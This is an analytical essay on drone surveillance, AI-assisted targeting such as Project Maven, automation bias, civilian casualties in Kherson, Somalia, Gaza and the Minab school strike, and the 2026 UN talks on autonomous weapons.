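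In May 2025 the UN's Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reported that Russian drone attacks had killed almost 150 civilians in Kherson province since July 2024 and injured hundreds more. Operators had followed people on foot, on bicycles and in cars, and had attacked ambulances. The commission relied on residents' accounts and on drone footage that Russian channels had posted online, some of it with messages telling people to leave. It concluded that the attacks were deliberate and amounted to the crime against humanity of murder. In October 2025 it extended its findings to parts of the neighbouring Dnipropetrovsk and Mykolaiv regions and added a finding of forcible transfer. Russia denies targeting civilians.

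The UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine reported in January 2026 that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, up from 226 killed and 1,528 injured in 2024. The figures include victims in Russian-occupied territory. Much of the increase must reflect the number of drones in use. Some operators will also have mistaken civilian cars for military ones, but error is a poor explanation when an operator chases a cyclist down a street or a channel publishes the video afterwards.

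The clear picture that shows a crew when to hold fire to spare a child also helps an operator who wants to empty a town find the people still there. The fifth premise therefore holds only if the people watching intend to avoid killing civilians and answer to someone who will enforce this, a condition its defenders seldom state.

### Whether long watching makes operators more restrained

Some people hope that watching their targets will make drone crews careful. A Reaper crew may see a man eat with his family and walk his children to school for weeks before killing him, and then stay to look at the bodies. A bomber pilot sees none of this. On this view, drone crews are closer to their victims than almost any other modern soldiers.

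Critics expect more video to lead to more civilian deaths. Philip Alston, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, warned in 2010 that people who fight through screens might develop a "PlayStation mentality" to killing. A remote crew sees silent figures a few pixels wide, who cannot see the crew and whose names it does not know. A crew that watches a man in order to kill him may also study him closely without feeling sympathy.

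Both sides appeal to the mental health of crews. In a 2014 survey by Wayne Chappelle and colleagues, 4.3 per cent of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators reported symptoms that suggested post-traumatic stress disorder. A 2013 study by Jean Otto and Bryant Webber found similar rates of mental health problems in the medical records of American drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft, after allowing for differences such as age and past deployments. One can read these figures as evidence that killing by video hurts people who are in no physical danger, or that it leaves most of them unharmed.

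Neither reading is much evidence about restraint, because restraint has to come before the strike that causes the distress. A crew that fires too readily may suffer for years, while a careful crew that rarely fires, and then only at men who are shooting, may sleep well. Symptoms also have other causes, such as night shifts and the strain of going home to a family between killings. Airmen who fear losing their flying status may not report symptoms. The figures do make it hard to believe the weakest version of the criticism, that every operator experiences the work as a game.

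Investigated strikes give mixed evidence on whether more video reduces civilian deaths. In Uruzgan, the drone crew watched families for hours and kept looking for rifles, while helicopter crews who had just arrived stopped firing when they saw women's clothes. What the crews noticed there mattered more than how long they had watched. In Kherson, operators with some of the closest views in modern war have deliberately killed civilians.

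Familiarity may also protect some people and not others. A crew that knows a household's routine can wait until the children have left, and may badly want to. But even if the father is innocent, the same crew may feel no doubt about him, having thought of him as a target since the first day.

Data on strikes that did not happen would be better evidence. If armed forces published how often crews who were free to fire chose to wait or call off the attack, and how long they had been watching, researchers could look for a connection between the two. They would still have to account for the fact that crews watch the most wanted men longest, and commanders are least willing to let those men go. The public usually sees only a few clips of cancelled attacks, like the one the Israeli military released two days before the strike on the Gaza beach.

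## What changes when software watches the feed

A crew may watch one household for weeks, but armed forces have too few analysts to watch most drone video that closely. In April 2017 the Pentagon approved Project Maven, a programme to search the video with software. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of the project, describes the demonstration that won officials over. For $120,000, a start-up had trained a program to put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared.

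Such software can't add facts that the camera did not record, so it doesn't affect the first premise of the case for video. It mainly affects the next two, because it may find things that viewers overlook but may also make mistakes that they believe.

### From pixels to a box marked "truck"

Computer vision is software that finds and labels objects in images. To build a detector, people draw boxes around the trucks, boats and human figures in many thousands of images and label each box. A neural network, which is a program with millions of adjustable numbers, produces its own boxes for the same images. Training adjusts these numbers a little at a time to bring the network's boxes closer to the human ones. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, engineers first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia.

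The detector processes live video frame by frame. It produces candidate boxes, each with a label and a score between 0 and 1, removes near-duplicates, and displays the boxes that score above a threshold. A tracking program links boxes from one frame to the next, so that truck number 14 keeps its number as it moves. If the truck passes under a bridge beside two similar trucks, the program may swap their numbers.

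Whoever sets the software's detection threshold has to choose between more false alarms and more missed objects. At a low threshold, the software flags a truck half hidden by a tree, but also many sheds and boulders. Raising the threshold removes these false alarms, but the software then misses the truck.

The software's confidence score depends on how closely a patch of the picture resembles the training images, but it is easy to mistake for the probability that a detection is correct. If the training images came from another country or season, most detections that score 0.9 may be wrong. In a 2021 test recounted by Military Times, an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25 per cent of the time while reporting 90 per cent confidence. The general who described the test blamed the training data.

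The objects are also tiny, and somebody is often trying to hide them. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has run Maven's computer vision since 2023. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then its head, compared the task to checking faces at passport gates in an article from The Cipher Brief, *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*. He said a traveller's face fills about 80 per cent of the gate camera's view, while the things his agency looks for fill about 0.02 per cent of a satellite image. The same share of a 1,280 by 720 pixel drone frame would be 184 pixels, a patch roughly 14 by 14.

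### What Maven does with the boxes

Palantir's Maven Smart System is a decision-support system. It gathers data, detects or ranks possible targets and presents them to the people who decide. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Manson describes the screen as "Google Earth for war", a map with white dots. Each dot is labelled with its elevation, its coordinates, what the object is, and whether it is friendly or hostile. The friendly or hostile label is somebody's judgement, but on the map it looks as certain as the measured elevation.

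To plot a detection on a map, the software has to convert it into a place and a time. It then has to work out whether a box on drone video, a radar return and an intercepted call from nearly the same spot belong to one thing or several. A wrong match could link a fighter's phone call to a farmer's truck.

An officer can then turn a dot into a candidate target. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated this in March 2026 and said that staff used to move detections by hand across eight or nine systems. The system then offers a choice of aircraft and weapons. During the Iran war it also used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to rank targets by strategic importance and draft legal justifications for strikes, according to Military Times. Maven began by helping with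 finding, one of the six steps in American doctrine, and now reaches well into the fourth, where staff weigh the target and the commander decides.

Ranking by importance tells a commander how much a strike would achieve if the description of the target is right, but not how likely the description is to be right. A headquarters in a ten-year-old record can therefore come above a rocket launcher that a drone filmed this morning. (Preliminary findings blame outdated intelligence for the American missile that hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, though it remains unclear whether AI contributed.)

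Whitworth said he always looks for several sources that point to the same identification. This is sound practice as long as the sources are independent. If an informant's tip sent the drone to a house, and an analyst then labelled the house because of the drone's visit, the map will show two entries that both depend on the tip. Merging the data can make this harder to notice, unless the screen shows where each entry came from.

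*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 people in the US military now use the system. Most of them can't know much about how any particular dot got on the system's display.

### Nine true alerts and a hundred false ones

Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass through a district in a week and ten are of interest. A detector finds 90 per cent of those ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

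0.90 × 10 = 9 true alerts

0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100 false alerts

About one alert in twelve is correct, yet the detector's maker could truthfully advertise 99 per cent accuracy, because it classified 99 per cent of all the vehicles correctly. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.9 per cent accurate. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.09 per cent.

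Analysts check the alerts. If they accept all nine true ones and reject 95 per cent of the false ones, they still approve about five innocent vehicles, so more than a third of the vehicles they approve are innocent, even though both the software and the analysts have done rather well. The numbers are invented, but the rarity of real targets causes the same problem here as it does with patterns of behaviour.

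The example also doesn't define "of interest". A detector could find every pickup with long objects in the back without showing whether any belongs to a fighter. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026), a paper by a former head of analysis at NGA who wants much more automation, notes that targeting requires finer labels than most analysis does, such as telling a T-72 tank from the newer T-90. Such a label nearly settles a tank's status, because in a war between armies hardly anyone except an army drives one, but the exact model of a pickup doesn't show whether its driver is a fighter.

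Object detection is therefore most useful where the type of object nearly establishes whether it is military. That may be why Maven proved useful in Ukraine. Kraus reports that from 2022 an American corps used it to pass the Ukrainians the positions of possible Russian targets, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. In Somalia or Kabul, where the targets drove ordinary cars and lived in ordinary houses, a strike cell could learn much less from a correct label.

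The harm a mistaken label causes also depends on how people act on it. An NGA official told Manson that Maven had helped to detect and intercept more than three dozen suspicious vessels, and Stanley said that Southern Command once used it to find a drug-running boat that a crew then boarded. theiceman's newsletter article *Why won't the Pentagon say if it's using AI* compares these cases with the boat strikes in the Caribbean and the Pacific. A boarding party can discover that the people on a boat are fishermen before anyone fires a missile at it. Southern Command refuses to say whether Maven has helped to pick boats for missile strikes, and a source told the newsletter that Special Operations Command did not use it in the strikes.

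### How accurate Maven has been

The published figures on Maven's accuracy are old. Its first models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 per cent, according to Manson's book, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). In Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Military Times was still quoting these numbers during the Iran war.

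Even at 60 per cent accuracy, software can find far more than more accurate human analysts, because it can search all the video. If a wide-area camera covered 1,000 vehicles of some type, and the two accuracy figures were the share of vehicles each would find, analysts with time to watch 1 per cent of the picture would find about eight. The software would find 600, along with false alarms that analysts would then have to sort out. The number of false alarms would depend on the software's threshold.

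Computer vision has improved a great deal since 2024, and Maven is probably better now than these figures suggest. Officials have mostly given evidence of its speed. Asked about progress, Whitworth said that processing delays had fallen by 80 per cent in a year, and in Breaking Defense (2025) he reported that one targeting cell had gone from hours to minutes in an exercise. A commander would need to know how many real targets the software misses and how many false ones it flags, with separate figures for day and night and for open desert and crowded streets, because a single average hides the conditions in which the software fails.

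Ihor Matviyuk, a Ukrainian engineer who runs a company that builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because of camouflage. His company leaves the final decision to a human operator.

### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 m away, a labourer named Barakat was going home from an olive press with two friends. Most of the American surveillance was pointed at the compound. According to The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), which draws on Manson's book, Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo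 and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by NPR and has never released the results.

By an engineer's standard, the software worked as its makers intended. It detected a real vehicle that people had overlooked and located it correctly. The detection did not show the commander who was inside. A vehicle close to a raid may well be bringing fighters, and he had soldiers on the ground to protect, so he may have had little time to find out.

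The three men might have got home if the software had also missed the vehicle. As software detects more vehicles, people will have to decide more often whether to strike. Unless their capacity to check who is inside grows too, some of those extra decisions will kill people like the Qurmos.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by US special forces, in December 2017. In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept compared the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. The first three rows of the table come from Bot Mutiny's summary of their analysis, and the last follows from the first two.

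| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the rise in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (roughly 9 of 64) to one in five (roughly 31 of 153), a difference that could easily be chance.

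Airwars builds such counts from local reports, which it grades. It rates a report "fair" if at least two credible sources support it and a force was probably or certainly active nearby. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists at least 91 civilian deaths from reports that are fair or confirmed by the US, which has confirmed five of those deaths. The four years in the new analysis total 104 deaths, so they presumably include weaker reports. Including them would distort the comparison if local reporting became more complete, or less rigorous, after 2017.

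A bigger problem is that the rules for strikes also changed. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, so strikes there no longer had to meet the near-certainty standard. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve them. Each change would likely produce more strikes, and probably more dangerous ones, with or without new software. The looser rules also applied for roughly the last eight months of the "before" period, which further weakens the comparison.

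Kraus recounts that the special operators in Somalia found Maven useless at first and disconnected it. They accepted it later, when a contractor helped them make it work, but even then more than half of its detections were wrong. December 2017 therefore does not mark when the software began to influence strikes, and Maven must have had no influence on some of the 153 strikes.

The analysis can't show that the software caused deaths, and Airwars and The Intercept don't claim that it does. Their narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence the software reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, stands. But the same confounding would also have hidden a real benefit. Researchers could separate the software's effect from other causes if they knew which strikes had used it, but the Pentagon rarely discloses this. Airwars reports that a Central Command official said Maven had helped to identify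 the more than 85 targets that American forces struck in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, but researchers can't measure the software's effect from one acknowledged batch of strikes with nothing to compare it with.

### When the machine disagrees

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. A person with this bias may act on a false alert or fail to look at something because no alert appeared.

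In 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues published two experiments in which 558 participants played the operators of an armed drone. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them photographs of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike. Each participant then saw eight pictures in a few seconds, each marked as an enemy or a friend. One picture came back without its mark, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or a friend and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and the participant could change the answer.

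The robot's advice was random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their judgement nearly six times in ten in the first experiment and about two times in three in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent before the advice to about 50 per cent afterwards. When the robot happened to agree, they grew more confident.

The task relied on a glimpse and a memory, and the participants were students and online volunteers, so strike crews with a recording to replay may well hold out better. It was also not foolish to defer. Someone who is right 70 per cent of the time and believes that the machine is right 80 per cent of the time should give way when they disagree, because on those assumptions the person's own answer has only a 37 per cent chance of being correct:

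0.7 × 0.2 ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.37

The participants' mistake was to assume, without evidence, that the machine was good. An officer has similarly little evidence when the map shows a dot but no error rate for that kind of object in that kind of weather.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) studied who is most likely to defer to AI. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then offered them advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public rather than officers, but a force that issues such a system to 100,000 people will probably have many users who know only a little about AI.

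Evidence from real operations is thin. One officer told Manson that he agreed with Maven's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." That could be automation bias, or an experienced officer approving a series of tanks that were easy to identify. Checking how often he rejected Maven's wrong conclusions would show which it was.

Pierson recommends a change that could worsen the other half of the bias, failing to look where there is no alert. She wants software to search all imagery first and analysts to scan by hand only when they can justify it. Her reason is strong, since no workforce can keep up with the volume. But in the example of the 10,000 vehicles, the detector misses one of the ten that matter, and under her rule probably nobody would see it or learn that the software had missed it. Analysts could guard against this by regularly watching a random sample of the video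 that produced no alerts.

### Software that looks for civilians

A Google engineer who opposed the company's work on Maven told Manson, "People always say it will save lives. And they don't really specify how." Kraus answers that AI can rapidly spot civilians and warning signs that people miss. During an early raid in which the military used Maven, an algorithm did detect someone hiding in bushes whom none of the screeners had noticed. Such software can also find hidden children if someone trains it to do so and shows the crew the results.

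A member of the Maven team has claimed that the ten people killed in Kabul in August 2021 would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. This is at least possible for the children, because the footage showed signs of a child before launch and software that detects human figures can monitor a feed continuously. The software would have done much less for Zemari Ahmadi, whom the strike cell saw clearly. It would have needed a record of whose office he was visiting to clear him, and the military had no usable one.

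Better detection can reduce the risk to civilians only so far. In the earlier example of a hundred houses, a crew that saw nobody still faced a one in four chance that civilians were inside. If software raised the share of occupied houses where the video revealed civilians from 50 to 70 per cent, that chance would fall to one in six, and the civilians still missed would be indoors, where the camera could not see them.

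False alarms also do much less harm when the software is used to detect civilians. A detector that wrongly flags a hundred vehicles as carrying fighters puts a hundred families at some risk. Mistaking dogs and bundles for children only makes the crew look again, which may take only a minute each time if no troops are in danger. A force could therefore set a very low threshold for flagging possible civilians, though not so low that crews learn to ignore the alerts. In Uruzgan the crew argued with human screeners who reported children, and it would have found a box on the screen easier to dismiss.

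Software could also compare pictures with documents. Whitworth described tests of models that link what computer vision finds in an image with information in text, and said they were making positive identification more complete. Such a program might flag that the vehicles on the screen match a convoy in an aid group's plan, or that the radio message has "possible children" where the screener wrote "children", but only if somebody has given it the document. The World Central Kitchen convoy's plan never reached the brigade.

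This case is reasonable but has little direct evidence behind it. The person in the bushes is an anecdote, and the tests measured identification, not whether lives were saved. Pierson points to radiology, where software marks possible tumours and doctors make the diagnosis. The comparison supports the claim that software can notice what specialists overlook. But in radiology a biopsy later shows whether the mark was right, and engineers can use the result to improve the program. Getting similar feedback after a strike requires someone to find out who died. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection by about 90 per cent and Central Command's casualty assessment team from ten people to one, according to Politico reporting in Military Times. Those teams could have supplied the examples needed to train software to detect civilians.

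## What human oversight needs in order to be real

The cuts that removed most of the Pentagon's casualty assessors also removed people who checked targets before strikes. Officials usually say that a person still approves every attack, whatever the software recommends. Witnesses told Congress in September that this approval may not be enough, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

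### Approval and control

Formal approval is a recorded yes from someone entitled to give it. Human control is a person's real ability to understand, shape and stop a use of force. An officer who clicks "accept" on a target that he has no means of checking has approved the strike without controlling it. To control it, he needs:

- current information about the target and the people near it;
- enough time to examine that information;
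- the competence to question it, which includes knowing how often its source is wrong;
- the authority to stop the strike, in practice as well as on paper;
- a usable alternative, such as waiting or sending someone to look.

Different strikes have lacked different things that oversight needs. The Kabul cell watched for eight hours without learning whose office the driver was visiting. The screeners who followed the Uruzgan convoy reported children but had no power to stop the helicopters. At Baghuz the commander could have asked for a better camera, but his allies might have lost their position while he waited for one.

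An officer who has four of the five may still have no real control, because one gap can make the rest useless. For example, a lawyer with enough time and the power to refuse any strike will still approve one on a school if the file describes the building as a naval headquarters and gives her no reason to doubt it.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg News investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12.

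The Pentagon has not published its own investigation. Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from unnamed officials who took part in it and talked to Bloomberg, and they said there were limits on what they could share.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of the Revolutionary Guard, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite images found that a wall separating it from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2017 the school also had its own entrances. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school had a website and was active on social media. American target records still listed the site as a Guard facility.

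At least one American analyst noticed the change. In 2019 the analyst logged remarks about it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which staff use to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* identifies that database as MIDB, which was built in the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years late. Presumably someone had to copy the remarks into MIDB by hand, and nobody did.

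In the last days of February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault. Negotiations with Iran had just collapsed, and staff had days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets, according to The New Indian Express. The planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and put the Guard's navy high on the list. Staff loaded the school, under its old label, into the military's targeting software, Maven, along with the other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.

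People then reviewed the target, in a process that traditionally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Investigators found that confidence in the military label stayed high from stage to stage. If the reviewers all trusted the same database entry, the later reviews added little to the first.

Some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why. Palantir, which makes the system, told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in intelligence. It also said there is no evidence its software was to blame. Two people who know its contracts said the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but users often form their own ideas of what such a tool does.

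This was apparently also automation bias, since people took the absence of a warning as evidence that the record was current. The absence of a warning is not evidence if the system never gives one, and each reviewer who relies on it has a reason to check less.

UN investigators concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". They found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack amounted to the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, the Hindustan Times reports. The finding is not binding, and the Pentagon declined to comment. In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth were planning to withhold the Pentagon's report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.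 Both the House and Senate drafts of the annual defence bill contain language to force the report's release.

### Whether people or software were at fault

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites sources, including former military officials, who point to the thousands of staff who gather intelligence and maintain target lists over decades. The compound was a fixed site that the military already knew about, while AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti thinks a machine would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since software can compare images and read public records faster than any analyst. Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, who had no inside knowledge, similarly told Military Times that the strike almost certainly used coordinates that someone had supplied.

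Albergotti was writing in March, six months before officials described how heavily some staff had relied on Maven, but the two accounts are compatible. People created the record, failed to correct it and approved the strike. No one has reported that software invented the target or mistook a playground for a parade ground. The software seems to have mattered because it let staff get through the list faster than they could check it, and because some of them thought it was doing the checking. Work on target lists that used to take hours took several minutes.

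Karen Gibson, a retired general who once ran intelligence at Central Command, has said that a commander, not a machine or a software engineer, will always be held responsible. This is a sound rule about blame, but it does not give the commander any control beforehand. Blaming people is also an awkward way to defend AI-assisted targeting, because the military offers human approval as the safeguard against the software's mistakes. If people let an outdated label through every stage, that safeguard is weaker than its defenders suppose.

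### Whether a fresh look would have prevented it

A new satellite photograph would very probably have shown the evidence, because the walls, entrances and pitch were permanent. Nobody needed to watch the site for hours or catch the right moment, as the crews over Kabul had to.

Live video might have shown children arriving, since the missiles struck on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. But if the Americans had sent a slow drone to circle over the coast on the first morning, they could have lost both the drone and the element of surprise. The drone would also have had to be there early, because a Tomahawk flies at about the speed of an airliner and takes nearly an hour to travel 800 km.

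Even a new photograph might have been misread. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery the military used was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, after the pitch and the painted walls had appeared. Unless the image was too coarse to show these features, the people who used it did not treat them as a warning.

Albergotti describes a step that might have helped at Minab. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers look over the targets again, and if they notice an anomaly they can ask for computer vision to compare old and new images in detail. It is unclear whether anyone requested this for Minab. The weakness is that the comparison starts only after a person becomes suspicious, and a reviewer who sees a walled building with a sports pitch, labelled as a military facility, may reasonably think it is a barracks.

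Looking at the building again would probably have prevented the strike if someone had asked what it was now, instead of whether it was still standing at the coordinates, and if the answer had reached the target record. An analyst looked in 2019 and saw the change, but the school stayed on the target list for seven more years.

An internet search might have worked as well as a satellite for identifying the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts want software to compare every target with public maps and pass any mismatch to a person. Even by hand, at 20 minutes a target, 50 analysts could check 1,000 targets in less than seven hours. American doctrine has an optional procedure, called vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it isn't clear whether Central Command used it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven,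 said there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field for two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

### A thousand targets in a day

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One reviewer working through that day without a break would have had 86 seconds for each:

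86,400 seconds ÷ 1,000 targets ≈ 86 seconds

Fifty teams working in parallel would have had 72 minutes each. Neither figure is the time anyone actually spent. Staff had reviewed many of the targets earlier, some years earlier, so the arithmetic measures only the strain on the system. An early review also becomes less reliable if the target changes. Whoever first classified the Minab site may have done so carefully and correctly when the site was still part of the base.

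A fast pace can still allow care if staff can spend more time on the doubtful targets. Fifty teams have 1,200 team-hours in a day. If 900 of 1,000 targets are radars and missile launchers that need ten minutes each, they take 150 team-hours, which leaves more than ten for each of the other 100. But staff would have to sort the targets by their labels, and the school's label would have put it among the easy ones.

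The best-known claim about rushed approvals comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, described spending about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was a man, although they knew the program was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

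The Israeli military denied this, saying that it does not use AI to identify terrorists, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Both accounts could be true if officers skipped the required examination, since the military was describing the system's purpose and rules while the officers were describing what they did. The officers are anonymous and outsiders cannot check their account, but several of them described the same practice, and Israel has published no figures for how long its reviews take.

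Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm that a target is a tank, but it is far too short to establish whether a man belongs to Hamas. The check that the officers described, which was of the target's sex, did not try to establish this. If a tenth of the 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, and a check of sex would have removed only the women and girls among them. The size of the list does not explain the haste. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could check the whole list in about five weeks of ordinary working hours, and thirty officers could have spent ten minutes on each name in the same time.

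The 86 seconds is an average that doesn't show how anyone worked, so treating it as equivalent to the 20 seconds, which comes from testimony about how some officers worked, overstates what is known about Iran. It may also understate the problem in Gaza, where the officers said they were not checking the fact that mattered.

### What the rules ask for

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the United States said the appropriate level varies with the weapon, the setting and the task. It added that the standard concerns human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control.

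The standard is flexible for good reason. A ship's defensive gun may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, and waiting for a sailor to approve each shot would take too long to save the ship. But such a flexible standard is hard to break. An officer with 20 seconds and an old file has exercised some judgement, and the directive does not define how much is enough. It also governs weapons, so software that only recommends targets to people mostly falls outside it. American policy has meanwhile encouraged such software. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo that made Maven an official programme and pushed every service to adopt it by September.

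The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, as well as for human judgement and control. It would limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, because the status of other objects can change. A civilian bus becomes a military objective while it carries soldiers, and may be an ordinary bus again by the time the weapon strikes. The same reasoning applies to a building that used to belong to a naval base, whether a machine or a person selects it.

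Other writers think both approaches look for control in the wrong place. Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch scholar of targeting, argued in 2019 that armed forces exercise control through the whole targeting process, in which many people set objectives, study targets, choose weapons and impose limits. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see what it hits. Any human control over that bomb lies mostly in what other people did days earlier.

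The Minab strike supports this view, because the decisive failures came long before the launch. The officer who gave the final order could hardly have discovered the school by looking harder at the screen. But when control is spread over a whole process, it may belong to nobody. Each office involved in the strike could point to another that should have caught the mistake. Someone near the end of the process therefore still needs the power to stop a strike, and enough current information to know when to do so.

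### The UN talks of 2026

Diplomats have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. They use the term for weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention in either step. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a remotely operated drone is not an autonomous weapon if its operator makes all of these decisions.

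A group of government experts worked on a text from 2024 to 2026. Its December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under this draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and make sure people can switch the weapon off in time. They should also provide training and understandable displays, and take measures against automation bias. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged delegates to keep this kind of detail and to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control".

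The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after late changes. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened it. The final version still affirms the need for human control and judgement, but no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Their removal is a serious loss because an operator who cannot predict or explain what a weapon will do is poorly placed to question it.

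Governments also disagree about what they accepted. Turkey's delegate said for the record, according to a United Nations transcript, that the words "control and human judgment" create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. A week later, Russia's delegate called human control important but said its forms and methods should be left to each state, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

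The review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. Because the treaty's members decide by consensus, the opponents could block a stronger outcome. Delegates agreed to work for two more years to "develop" an instrument, after some objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

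Even the treaty that campaigners want would probably not have applied at Minab, because people chose the school and the missiles flew to the coordinates they were given. The existing duty to take feasible precautions did apply, because it covers any attack, whatever software the staff used. The drafts' provisions on training, displays and automation bias would suit systems like Maven very well, and states can adopt them without waiting for a treaty.

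### Remedies

Krebs proposes telling decision-makers when viewers disagree, designing displays that show the limits of the imagery, and training people in what sensors and viewers tend to get wrong. Her proposals are meant for live video but fit a target file equally well. A display could show, beside each label, the date of the last image and the date someone last confirmed the building's use. The analyst's remark in 2019 was in effect a disagreement with the record, and a commander who had read "Revolutionary Guard facility, disputed in 2019" would have had a reason to question the label.

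Warnings that target data are out of date help only if a command also has the people to update the files. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some American target data were 10 or 20 years old. If 900 of 1,000 files carry that warning, staff with only days to finish their work will learn to click past it.

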